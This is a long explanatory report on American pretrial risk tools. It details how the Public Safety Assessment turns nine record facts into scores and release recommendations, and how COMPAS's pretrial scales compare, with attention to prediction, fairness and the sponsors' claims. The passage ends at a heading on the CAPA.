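# The Public Safety Assessment: how the pretrial risk tool works, what is claimed for it, and how it compares with COMPAS

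## The pretrial release decision and the tools that inform it

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points formula that American courts use when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. It uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal record to produce two scores, one for the likelihood of missing court and one for the likelihood of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, paid for its development, and any court may use it for free. People most often compare it with COMPAS, a commercial suite of risk and needs scales from Northpointe, now called equivant. With either tool, a judge makes the release decision, usually within a couple of days of the arrest and with little information.

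### From arrest to first appearance

Procedure differs between states. In California, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), a police officer normally brings the arrested person to the county jail for booking. The sheriff then checks whether the person qualifies for "cite and release", which means release on a signed promise to appear. Those who don't qualify can immediately post bail at the amount the county's bail schedule sets for the charge. Most people who post bail use a commercial bail bond company, which typically charges 10 per cent of the bail, or $2,000 on bail of $20,000, and generally keeps the fee even if prosecutors never file a case.

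Everyone else waits for a judge. California law generally requires the first hearing, the arraignment, within 48 hours of arrest, not counting Sundays and holidays. The judge can release the person on their own recognizance, which means they promise to return but deposit no money. Standard conditions include staying in the area and keeping away from victims, and the judge can add GPS tracking or regular check-ins with a pretrial officer. The judge can also set bail or order detention until the case ends. In 35 of the state's 58 counties, a judge can decide before the arraignment using a written risk report, and some courts review those reports around the clock.

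*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what the judge knew at hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the person had lived or worked in the county and whether they had family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added something about the arrest or the person's record. On that basis, the judge chose a signature bond, Wisconsin's name for own-recognizance release, in about three-quarters of the 1,891 cases analysed and required cash in the rest.

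Many people are released before trial without a judge looking at a risk score. California's courts, excluding Los Angeles, which supplied no data, reported about 281,000 pretrial releases in the year to June 2025. About 132,000 of these were citation releases by jails, and about 82,000 were releases on bail. Judges ordered the remaining 67,000 or so, just under a quarter, after reviewing a risk report.

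### What the law lets a judge weigh

A person awaiting trial is legally innocent, so a court can't use jail or bail as punishment. *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the two accepted purposes of pretrial restrictions: ensuring the person returns to court and, where the facts support it, protecting the public.

Federal law and the laws of Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both the risk of failure to appear (FTA, missing a required court date) and the risk of new crime. When Imai and colleagues wrote, New York's statute had judges consider only the risk of FTA. A tool designed to combine the two risks into a single score is awkward in a state where judges may consider only one of them.

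States also differ on cash bail. In 2023 Illinois became the first state to end it completely (Coalition to End Money Bond, *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect*, 2026). Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, dropped cash bail as the norm only for misdemeanours, under a 2019 settlement. *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the policy survived a legal challenge. California still allows cash bail, but since a 2021 ruling by its Supreme Court, *In re Humphrey*, judges must consider what the person can afford.

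Not all states require a risk tool. *State Laws on RATs* (risk assessment tools), an advocacy group's survey of the rules around 2020 for the Media Mobilizing Project, reports that Arizona required courts with pretrial services to use an approved tool, while Arkansas had no such requirement.

### Why reformers wanted a formula

A bail schedule sets bail based only on the charge. Two people booked for the same offence face the same bail amount, even if one has never missed a court date and the other has missed five, and whoever can pay is released. In an early Laura and John Arnold Foundation announcement of PSA pilot sites, Rebecca Berch, then Chief Justice of Arizona, expressed the reformers' view that people who are no danger to the public and can be relied on to return to court shouldn't be in jail because they can't afford bail.

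*Beyond the Algorithm*, by Picard, Watkins and colleagues, cites a federal estimate that two in three people in local jails in 2016 had not yet been convicted. Pretrial detention seems to change how cases end. The Judicial Council of California cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, who found that detention raised the likelihood of conviction by 13 per cent, largely because it led more people to plead guilty who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped.

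A judge can assess each person instead of following a price list, but judges working quickly from a few pages may treat similar people differently and may bring their own biases. An actuarial tool is supposed to help with this. Researchers build one roughly as insurers set prices. They collect old cases, find which recorded facts went with later failures, and give each fact a weight. A new person's score is the sum of the weights that apply to them. The score describes a group of similar people and cannot show which of them will fail. Picard and colleagues built such a formula for research, using data on more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. About one in ten of the people it rated minimal-risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with more than seven in ten of those it rated high-risk.

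Picard and colleagues and the Judicial Council both read the research as favouring such formulas over unaided professional judgment. The main objection is that most tools rely on criminal history. If police have watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the scores can reproduce that disparity while making it look scientific. The R Street Institute, which supports the tools, urges states to replace offence-based bail schedules with individual review and to require a validated risk tool at the earliest bail decision, but it says a score should never be the only ground for detention.

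### The two tools and where courts use them

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, developed the PSA in 2013. According to the *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, its researchers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions because they wanted a formula that would work anywhere. Kentucky adopted the tool statewide that same year. By June 2015 the foundation had announced 21 more adopters, for a total of 29 (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, 2015). *Implementing the PSA*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts using the tool, currently lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users. It also lists many counties and cities, including Los Angeles, Chicago's Cook County and Milwaukee, and gives a 2026 start date for three counties. In California, 37 of the 58 counties use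 the PSA or are moving to it. They told the Judicial Council they chose it because staff can complete it from data collected at booking, without an interview. Each place must also write its own release conditions matrix, a table that matches scores to recommended conditions. APPR's *How the PSA Works* says that the tool does not replace the judge's discretion.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe designed in 1998, is older than the PSA and has broader uses. Agencies use its scales at several stages of a criminal case, and only some concern pretrial release. The most relevant here is the second version of the Pretrial Release Risk Scale (PRRS-II), an eight-item formula that gives a single score. COMPAS was less widely used for pretrial decisions than the PSA. Around 2019–20, the Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools* counted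 COMPAS in at least 11 counties, and the PSA in five whole states and 59 counties elsewhere.

That count is old, and COMPAS has no public register like APPR's to update it. The best recent evidence comes from California. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) records that Northpointe designed a new tool for the state in 2018, the California Pretrial Assessment (CAPA). Northpointe's *California Pretrial Assessment (CAPA) Validation Study* (2020) explains that San Diego County had been using the PRRS-II and needed a tool that met new state rules. By 2026 San Diego was the only California county using a Northpointe pretrial tool, a revised CAPA, and the Judicial Council listed no county under COMPAS. The company, now equivant, still markets software to pretrial agencies.

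### Does it predict, is it fair, and does it change anything?

Arguments about these tools often conflate three questions: whether the score predicts what people do after release, whether it treats groups fairly, and whether giving it to judges changes their decisions. A tool can do well on one and badly on another, and each question requires a different kind of evidence.

Prediction starts from the base rate, the share of all released people who fail. In Fulton County, Georgia, it was 24 per cent for new arrests, according to the study summaries in APPR's *PSA Research*. A useful score sorts people into groups with rates well above and well below that figure, but most people in the higher-rate groups may still not fail. In San Diego, the base rate for new arrests was 12 per cent, and the rate among people whom the CAPA rated high-risk was 29 per cent, so about seven in ten of them had no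 new arrest during the study.

The usual measure of how well a score sorts people is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. A coin toss gets 0.5. The PSA's new-arrest score got 0.65 in Fulton County, so it put such pairs in the right order about 65 times in 100. Northpointe cites one guideline under which 0.65 is good and another under which it is only acceptable. The company also rightly warns against reading the AUC as accuracy. The AUC depends only on rank order, so a formula that doubled everyone's estimated risk would have the same AUC.

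Researchers see pretrial outcomes only for people who were released, a problem statisticians call selective labels. In San Diego, Northpointe had CAPA scores for 7,987 people, but 1,009 of them stayed in jail, so nobody can know whether they would have returned to court. Three-quarters of those detained faced a felony charge, compared with 28 per cent of those released. If judges detain people who worry them for reasons the score misses, the high scorers they release will be those who seem unusually safe, and the score may look less predictive than it is. Other patterns of release could make it look more predictive than it is. California's official figures are more limited still, because the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024) counts outcomes only for released people whose cases have closed.

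Two measures of fairness dominate, and they can conflict. Calibration means that the same score goes with the same failure rate in every group. The New York research formula came close in its top category, where 72 per cent of black, 71 per cent of Hispanic and 70 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. It did worse in the middle, where the rates were 39, 33 and 26 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not fail whom the tool had rated high-risk. When Picard and colleagues merged their top two categories into one high-risk group, this rate was 23 per cent for black defendants, 17 per cent for Hispanic defendants and 10 per cent for white defendants.

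An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose "high risk" means a 60 per cent chance of a new arrest for everybody and "low risk" means 20 per cent, so calibration is perfect. In one group of 100 people, 50 get the high label. Twenty of those 50 are not arrested again, nor are 40 of the 50 low-risk people, so the false positive rate is 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. In another group of 100, only 20 people get the high label. Eight of them are not arrested again, nor are 64 of the 80 low-risk people, so the false positive rate is 8 out of 72, or 11 per cent. The false positive rates differ because the base rate of new arrests is 40 per cent in the first group and 28 per cent in the second.

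The best-known dispute about COMPAS began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on its use in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that, among people with no new arrest, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the tool's overall predictive accuracy was similar across races. This is a different measure from ProPublica's, so both could be right.

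Neither measure shows how a score affects judges' decisions. A judge may ignore the score, or may already have reached the same view from the file. Before-and-after comparisons usually can't isolate the score's effect, because courts rarely introduce a tool by itself. New Jersey, for example, started using the PSA in 2017 as part of a reform that also nearly eliminated cash bail, so a later fall in its jail population can't be attributed to the score alone. Imai and colleagues criticized earlier research for focusing on the accuracy and fairness of scores and mostly neglecting their effect on judges. They responded with a randomized trial in Dane County, where court staff calculated the PSA in every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit.

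## How the Public Safety Assessment turns nine facts into three scores

Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built the PSA under contract to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. They began the research in 2011, according to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019).

### The case data

The developers used data that others had collected. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, they looked for datasets that covered more than one jurisdiction and that researchers had already used to build or check a pretrial tool. Nine datasets qualified. Seven came from Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia, and covered 189 counties and cities. The other two came from the federal courts and covered all 94 federal judicial districts, bringing the total to 283 jurisdictions, which the foundation rounds up to 300. The jurisdictions are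 unevenly spread, with Kentucky alone accounting for 120 of the 189 counties and cities. For California, Texas and New York, the data include only federal cases. The records run from October 2001 to December 2011.

Published accounts give different case counts for the same collection. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives 1.5 million, and later documents give about 750,000. The nine datasets held 1,515,051 cases, but the developers based the formula only on the 746,525 in which the defendant got out of jail at some point before the case ended. They left out people who stayed in jail because those people had no pretrial outcomes to learn from. Stanford Law School adds that some cases were dropped because their records were incomplete.

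A third figure, 500,000, is the number of cases used in a separate check. APPR's research summary *The Public Safety Assessment* describes these as additional cases from a different mix of jurisdictions. They almost certainly didn't come from the discarded half of the original collection, where most people had no outcome to check. Testing on new cases matters because a formula fits the data used to develop it better than it fits new data. The developers also calculated accuracy figures on the development data, so those figures deserve less weight.

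### Choosing nine facts and weighting them

The datasets contained 960 candidate facts, including drug use, mental health, family situation, employment and housing. The developers first pooled results across datasets, then tested how well each fact alone predicted the three outcomes, and finally tested the facts together. The last step removes duplication, because if two facts each predict new arrests but mostly identify the same people, the second adds little.

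For the nine facts the developers kept, *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the rates of missed court dates and new arrests rose by "5 percent or more" when the fact was present. It doesn't specify whether a rise from 20 to 21 percent would qualify, or only a rise from 20 to 25. The rate of violent arrests nearly doubled. The developers also found that facts from interviews didn't improve the predictions, so every fact in the final formula comes from records.

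The developers set the points using logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each fact shifts the odds of an outcome when the other facts stay the same. Suppose 20 per cent of people without a pending charge are arrested again, which is odds of 1 to 4. If pending charges had an odds ratio of 2, otherwise similar people with a pending charge would have odds of 2 to 4, or a 33 per cent chance. Lowenkamp told Stanford Law School that the points come from these odds ratios, which the developers rounded to make scoring easier and to help the formula work in new places.

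Besides rounding, the PSA simplifies the underlying model by adding points where the model multiplies odds ratios. Eight points therefore don't mean twice the risk of four. Finding out what a score means requires counting how often people with that score failed.

### The points and the scales

The PSA adds up points from the nine facts separately for each of three outcomes. This table combines the points in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the fact doesn't count towards that outcome, and any answer not listed adds no points.

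| Fact | Answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | Yes | – | – | 1 extra |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
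| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 or 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| | 3 or more | – | 2 | 2 |
| Missed hearings in past two years | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| | 2 or more | 4 | 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | Yes | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Maximum** | | **7** | **13** | **7** |

The table has more than nine rows because some facts combine. A single violent felony conviction, for instance, adds two points to the new arrest score, one for being a felony and one for being violent. Ten non-violent misdemeanour convictions add the same single point as one. A conviction from thirty years ago counts as much as one from last year, and only missed hearings count for less as they get older.

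The next table shows how the totals convert to scores, along with the failure rates that Stanford Law School lists for each score in the development data.

| Score | FTA points | Missed court | NCA points | New arrest | Violence points | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0–1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 1–2 | 15% | 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 3–4 | 23% | 3 | 3.9% |
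| 4 | 3–4 | 31% | 5–6 | 30% | 4 (flag) | 4.3% |
| 5 | 5–6 | 35% | 7–8 | 48% | 5 (flag) | 6.1% |
| 6 | 7 | 40% | 9–13 | 55% | 6–7 (flag) | 11.1% |

Judges see the scores for failure to appear and new criminal arrest (NCA) on the six-point scales. For violence, they see only whether there is a flag.

Failure rates rise with each step up a scale, but unevenly. The new-arrest rate rises 18 percentage points between scores 4 and 5, while the failure-to-appear rate rises only 5 points between scores 5 and 6. Among people with the highest failure-to-appear score, 60 per cent made all their court dates.

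The violence flag separates two groups that hardly differ at the threshold, since people just below it had a violent arrest rate of 3.9 per cent and people just above it had 4.3 per cent. APPR gives the rates as 1–3 per cent without the flag and 4–11 per cent with it, apparently by rounding 3.9 down to 3, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A flag requires four points and the current charge can supply at most three, so a person with no record and no other pending charge can't get a flag, even if the current charge is murder.

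### One case worked through

For example, suppose a 22-year-old charged with theft has a pending charge, one prior misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year. The conviction was for a non-violent offence and didn't bring a jail sentence long enough to count.

For failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 2. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4. For new arrest, age adds 2, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 1. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5. Theft isn't a violent offence, so the only violence points are 1 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. The total of 2 is below the threshold, so there is no flag.

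In the development data, 31 per cent of people with this FTA score missed court, and 48 per cent of people with this NCA score had a new arrest.

A small change to the facts can change a score substantially or not at all. If the arrest had come after the person's 23rd birthday, the NCA total would be 5 and the score would be 4, which was associated with a 30 per cent arrest rate. Without the pending charge, the NCA score would fall to 3, but the FTA score would still be 4, because FTA totals of 3 and 4 both convert to that score. If the old conviction had led to a two-week jail sentence, the NCA total would be 9 and the score would be 6, the maximum.

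### Deciding what counts

The arithmetic is simple, but APPR requires courts to automate it to avoid mistakes. Deciding whether an entry in someone's record qualifies is harder. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) sets the rules. Staff may assess only adults whom police have arrested and booked into jail. They use adult records from local, state and national databases, and nothing the person tells them. If the state or national criminal history system is down, they aren't supposed to complete the assessment.

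A charge is pending if it hasn't reached its final outcome when the new arrest happens. This includes a case on hold while doctors assess whether the defendant is competent to stand trial, and a case a prosecutor has deferred while the defendant completes a programme. It excludes a case that went to a diversion programme before prosecutors filed charges. It also excludes a warrant the person first learned about in jail, because a court never released them on that charge.

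Some of the nine facts depend on local law. Suppose someone pleads guilty to a misdemeanour and is arrested again before being sentenced. Where a case ends with the guilty plea, the earlier charge counts as a conviction and adds 1 point to the new-arrest score. Where a case ends with the sentence, the charge is still pending and adds 3 points.

Missing court can have a similar effect. Suppose a 30-year-old with no record faces a non-violent charge, misses one hearing and is back in jail on a warrant. If the state treats the missed hearing only as grounds for a warrant, the person scores 3 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest. Some states charge it as a separate crime, often called bail jumping. In those states, the original case becomes a pending charge, and the same conduct produces scores of 4 and 3.

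The PSA counts an offence as violent if the person used force to injure someone physically, or tried to. Attempts, conspiracies and solicitation count, but offences of negligence or recklessness usually don't. Each jurisdiction turns the definition into a list of its own criminal statutes. These lists can be broader than the law's usual definition of a violent crime. San Francisco's list includes misdemeanour battery and misdemeanour elder abuse, which California's penal code doesn't class as violent (Skog and Lacoe, 2021, *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*). Staff look at every charge from the arrest, so a minor assault charge booked alongside a serious theft makes the current offence violent. If prosecutors later drop or change the violent charge, staff should rescore the current offence.

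A missed hearing counts if it came before the case ended and the court responded with a warrant or something similar. It doesn't count if the person was in jail at the time, but it does if they say they were in hospital or if nobody can confirm that they received the summons. Staff can tell the judge about the hospital but can't change the score. Missing one hearing that covers two cases counts as two failures. In the worked case, that would raise the FTA total from 4 to 6 and the score from 4 to 5.

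A prior sentence to incarceration counts only if the judge imposed at least 14 days in a single sentence. A 20-day sentence counts even if the person left after 10 days, but two 10-day sentences don't. A sentence of "time served" also counts if it is long enough. So a person who spent at least 14 days in jail because they couldn't pay bail, and was then sentenced to time served, gets 2 extra NCA points at every later arrest.

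*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the scoring as the same in all jurisdictions. This is true of the points and cut-offs, which courts can't alter under APPR's *PSA Core Requirements* (2022), but the definitions can vary slightly. When APPR clarified several of them in March 2022, it let places that had already validated the tool locally keep the 2020 rules, according to its announcement of the new *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022). Kentucky also differs in what it reports, because state law requires risk levels such as "low" and "moderate". Lowenkamp designed a version that produces them, according to Stanford Law School.

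### From scores to a recommendation

The recommendation for a given score, such as a 5, comes from the local release conditions matrix or its predecessor, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), not from the score itself. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the judge typically gets one printout with the scores, the nine answers, the past events behind those answers and the local recommendation.

According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a matrix has two parts. One is a grid with FTA scores along one side, NCA scores along the other, and a release level in each box. The other is a table of the conditions for each level, such as text reminders or monthly check-ins. Local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and pretrial staff write both parts together. At first they don't know how often people with each score fail in their county, so APPR suggests starting with the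 national figures and adjusting later.

The lines in the grid are policy choices. In Skog and Lacoe's example, one place may refuse to recommend release for anyone with more than a 45 per cent chance of arrest, while another may recommend release with intensive supervision for people whose chance is between 45 and 50 per cent. The right choice depends on how much risk a community will accept in return for keeping fewer people in jail, so it can't be settled with data.

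These choices can lead to very different supervision for the 22-year-old in the worked case, who has an FTA score of 4, an NCA score of 5 and no flag. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from rural California, assigns those scores to Level 2 of three. The person gets court reminders, checks in by phone and may have conditions specific to the case. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* assigns the same scores to Level IV of five, which means intensive supervision with two face-to-face meetings and two phone calls a month.

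Older frameworks could be harsher, so the same nine facts could lead to a phone check-in in one place and a recommendation of cash bail in another. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the framework used during the randomized trial recommended a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise, according to *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021). This 22-year-old would have been recommended for cash bail. Arizona's version, described in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), added the two scores. A total of 9 or more generally put the person in the top category, "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended".

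Many places also add rules based on the charge, because the PSA mostly ignores how serious the current offence is. In APPR's example, someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge would get a low release level from the grid alone. Arizona's framework automatically put anyone charged with murder, robbery or sexual assault, and anyone with a violence flag, in the top category. It raised the recommendation by one level for domestic violence and several other charges. New Orleans raises the level by one for a violence flag.

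Such rules can change a large share of recommendations. San Francisco's framework started with 12 groups of offences that automatically produced "Release Not Recommended", and the city later added seven more. The framework also had a list of charges that raised supervision by one level. Skog and Lacoe found that the charge rules changed the recommendation for 26 per cent of the people released and 33 per cent of those detained throughout their case. For these people, the final recommendation came partly from a local list of crimes, which is close to the charge-based approach the PSA was supposed to replace. APPR advises courts to keep exceptions few for this reason.

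APPR has since narrowed what a matrix should do. Its guide leaves out cash bail and also detention, which APPR regards as a legal decision for a judge to make after a hearing. APPR also calls the conditions "presumptive" instead of recommended, meaning that they are a starting point when the judge knows nothing else relevant. San Francisco was still using its old framework in 2021. According to Utah Courts' *Decision-Making Frameworks (DMFs) by County*, seven Utah counties have customised frameworks, the others share a standard one, and each framework depends on the supervision available locally.

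APPR's own guide shows a weakness in the logic of the grid. People with higher scores get more supervision, and two studies that APPR cites found that supervision helps higher-risk people return to court. But APPR also reports that studies have failed to show that supervision reduces new arrests, apart from one that found a benefit only after 180 days or more. So even if a high NCA score is correct, the matrix has no proven way to reduce the risk of a new arrest. For lower-risk people, supervision either made no difference or was associated with worse results. Court reminders have better support. They improved appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, and they cost little enough to send to everyone, whatever their score.

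### What the sponsors claim for it

The foundation and APPR have made many claims for the PSA over the years. In roughly their own terms, these are the main ones:

- It improves the accuracy of predictions about who will return to court and stay out of trouble (APPR).
- Its scores are informative in any American jurisdiction, because the developers looked for facts that predicted failure across many of them. Greiner and colleagues describe this as one of the project's two aims.
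- It avoids interviews, which are expensive and can create legal problems. This was the project's other aim. The developers add that it loses no predictive power as a result.
- It was the first tool to report missed court dates and new arrests separately and to flag violence, where earlier ones merged the risks into one score (*Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*).
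- It uses "neutral" information and doesn't rely on race, ethnicity or geography (Laura and John Arnold Foundation).
- It makes decisions more effective and consistent (APPR).
- It moves courts away from decisions based on the charge or on money, so that the small number of people who need to be in jail stay there and most others go home (Laura and John Arnold Foundation).
- It can raise release rates without more missed court dates or more crime (APPR).
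- It is transparent, since anyone can read the formula and APPR requires every report to show the nine answers as well as the scores.

The points are public, so readers can check the last claim themselves, and defence lawyers can recalculate a client's scores from *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The scoring worksheet used to be confidential, according to Greiner and colleagues, and the foundation's 2015 framework for Arizona carries a notice forbidding anyone to copy it.

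It is just as easy to confirm that the formula leaves out race, but much harder to establish whether the remaining facts are neutral. The claims about accuracy, consistency and release rates all need evidence from courts. APPR words the broadest of these claims carefully, writing that the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements, is associated with improved pretrial outcomes".

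## How COMPAS scores people awaiting trial, and who may see its formula

COMPAS includes several formulas that predict different things, rather than a single points table like the PSA's. Four of them come up in arguments about pretrial release, and Northpointe has published the weights of only one, the CAPA.

| Formula | What it predicts | What goes in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Recidivism Risk | Any new offence within two years | Criminal record, friends who commit crimes, drug use, early delinquency | 1 to 10 |
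| Violent Recidivism Risk | A new offence against a person | Age, age at first arrest, past violence, past non-compliance, school and work problems | 1 to 10 |
| PRRS-II | A missed court date or new felony arrest before trial | Eight items, including employment | 1 to 10 |
| CAPA | A missed court date or new arrest before trial | Seven items from records | 0 to 11 |

A fair comparison with the PSA has to start with the PRRS-II and the CAPA, which Northpointe also built to inform pretrial release decisions. Comparisons often use the wrong COMPAS scores. ProPublica's analysis of Broward County used the recidivism scores, and Wisconsin's *Loomis* case, the best-known court ruling on COMPAS, concerned a prison sentence.

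### The full questionnaire

Northpointe designed the full questionnaire for corrections staff who supervise people and plan their treatment. According to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the questionnaire has 41 scales, 16 of them only for women. Most of the scales describe a person's traits and circumstances, such as boredom, social isolation, money problems and crime in the family, and don't predict anything. Each agency chooses which scales to use, so two agencies that use COMPAS may ask different questions and get different scores.

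The general recidivism scale predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. For the violent scale, Northpointe gives the structure of the formula but prints the letter *w* in place of every weight:

Violent risk = −(w × age) − (w × age at first arrest) + (w × history of violence) + (w × school and work problems) + (w × history of non-compliance)

Age carries a lot of weight. Northpointe's example is a 51-year-old man whom police first arrested at 33. His five past arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences put him in the top tenth for history of violence, but his violent risk score is 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, the score would be 8. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest can get a high violent risk score without any arrest for violence.

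The current offence doesn't count on this scale. Northpointe's research found that a violent current charge did not help to predict later violence in general. The PSA's developers, by contrast, gave a violent current charge two of the four points needed for a flag. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since Northpointe first built its scale with people on probation or awaiting sentence, and the PSA's developers were predicting arrests before trial.

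The software then converts the raw score into a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group. A 4 means that about 30 per cent of the group look less risky and 60 per cent look more risky. In the 2012 version, agencies could choose among eight comparison groups, four for each sex: prison or parole, jail, probation, and a mixture. The same answers can therefore produce a 4 in one place and a 6 in another. Northpointe warns that if the comparison group is very violent, a low score doesn't mean a low risk of violence. The PSA uses no comparison group, so a given number of points converts to the same score everywhere.

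In the guide, Northpointe lists seven studies of how well the two recidivism scales predict. All seven followed people under state corrections, probation or parole agencies in Michigan, New York and California, rather than people awaiting trial.

### Broward County's use before trial

Broward County used these scales at the pretrial stage anyway. The county sheriff's office started using COMPAS in May 2008 and later had a team at Florida State University test it. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked.

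Pretrial staff used eight parts of the questionnaire: criminal involvement, non-compliance, past violence, current violence, unstable housing, substance abuse, education and work. About half the information came from official records and the rest from an interview. The software then produced three scores from 1 to 10, for violence, recidivism and failure to appear. It did so five years before the PSA, whose developers claim theirs was the first tool to report the risks separately.

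To set supervision, though, county staff combined all three scores into one. People with a combined score of 1 to 5 reported in person every other month and phoned in weekly. Those who scored 6 or 7 reported monthly, phoned in twice a week and had several weekly contacts with a case manager. For scores of 8 or above, the recommendation was electronic monitoring. In its *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment*, APPR forbids courts to combine PSA scores this way.

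The first-appearance judge, John Hurley, began receiving the COMPAS scores in March 2009, but Blomberg and colleagues found it hard to tell how much he relied on them. They also found no earlier research that had tested whether COMPAS predicted missed court dates or new arrests before trial, although the county had been supervising people according to the scores for about two years.

Their own study only partly filled the gap. They counted new arrests over fixed periods of one to twelve months after release from jail. They also couldn't link a missed hearing to a particular case, so some of the missed hearings they counted may have been for an older case than the one that led to the COMPAS score.

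### The PRRS-II item by item

Northpointe built a formula for pretrial release in 2009 and 2010. The first version included the person's age, and the second, the PRRS-II, left it out. Stanford Law School (2019) published the eight items, listed here beside the closest facts in the PSA.

| PRRS-II item | Closest fact in the PSA |
|---|---|
| Number of pending charges or holds | Whether there is a pending charge |
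| Category of the most serious current offence | Whether the current offence is violent |
| Number of jail sentences of more than 30 days | Whether there was a sentence of 14 days or more |
| Number of missed court hearings | Missed hearings, with recent ones counting for more |
| Number of arrests or charges while on pretrial release | None |
| History of drug abuse (yes or no) | None |
| Length of time in the current community | None |
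| Employment (full time, part time, unemployed, not in the labour force) | None |

The PSA uses age, prior convictions and prior violent convictions, which the PRRS-II does not use. The fifth item of the PRRS-II counts arrests, even those that never led to a conviction, whereas the PSA counts only convictions and pending charges.

Staff can answer six of the items from court records and case files, but they need an interview to establish employment and length of residence. Northpointe has described the residence item both as time in the current community or neighbourhood and as time at the current residence. The two lengths of time differ for someone who has moved within the same neighbourhood.

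To calculate a score, the software multiplies each answer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. It converts this raw total to a decile and then to a low, medium or high level. The formula can't handle missing answers.

The score predicts one combined outcome, which Northpointe calls pretrial misconduct and defines as either a missed court date or an arrest for a new felony. A new misdemeanour arrest doesn't count, though it would count as a new arrest under the PSA. A judge can't tell from a PRRS-II score of 8 whether someone is likely to miss a hearing or to commit a burglary.

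### How Northpointe developed it

The data came from 2,831 people charged with felonies in Kent County, Michigan, who took the full COMPAS assessment between January 2005 and December 2008 and were then released. The sample is far smaller than the PSA's 746,525 cases. Most of these people were supervised by the county's pretrial services. The rest were a random sample of people released without supervision, because checking the outcomes of everyone in that group would have required costly manual searches. The researchers could miss new felonies outside the county for the unsupervised group.

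They started with 38 facts from the questionnaire that they thought might matter, covering criminal history, work, education, housing, drugs and gangs. They dropped facts that overlapped heavily with others and used survival analysis, a method that considers both whether and how soon each person fails. They also shrank the weights towards zero. A formula tends to fit chance patterns in the data used to build it, and smaller weights make it less likely to predict worse than expected for new people.

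The first version had an AUC of 0.711 in the Kent County data, and removing age reduced it to 0.694. To estimate how much overfitting had inflated these figures, the researchers repeatedly resampled their cases and retested the formula. The adjusted AUCs were 0.688 with age and 0.673 without it. Dropping age reduced accuracy only slightly, and it makes a tool usable in places that forbid age as a factor. New York was one of them, according to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*.

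An adjusted AUC doesn't replace a test on new people, and in 2019 the company told Stanford Law School that it knew of no published study of the PRRS-II beyond its own development work. Northpointe cautioned that the results might not hold elsewhere or for people facing lesser charges, and advised each new jurisdiction to set its own deciles and cut-offs. In Kent County, the cut-offs put half of all cases in the medium level.

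### The CAPA and its seven items

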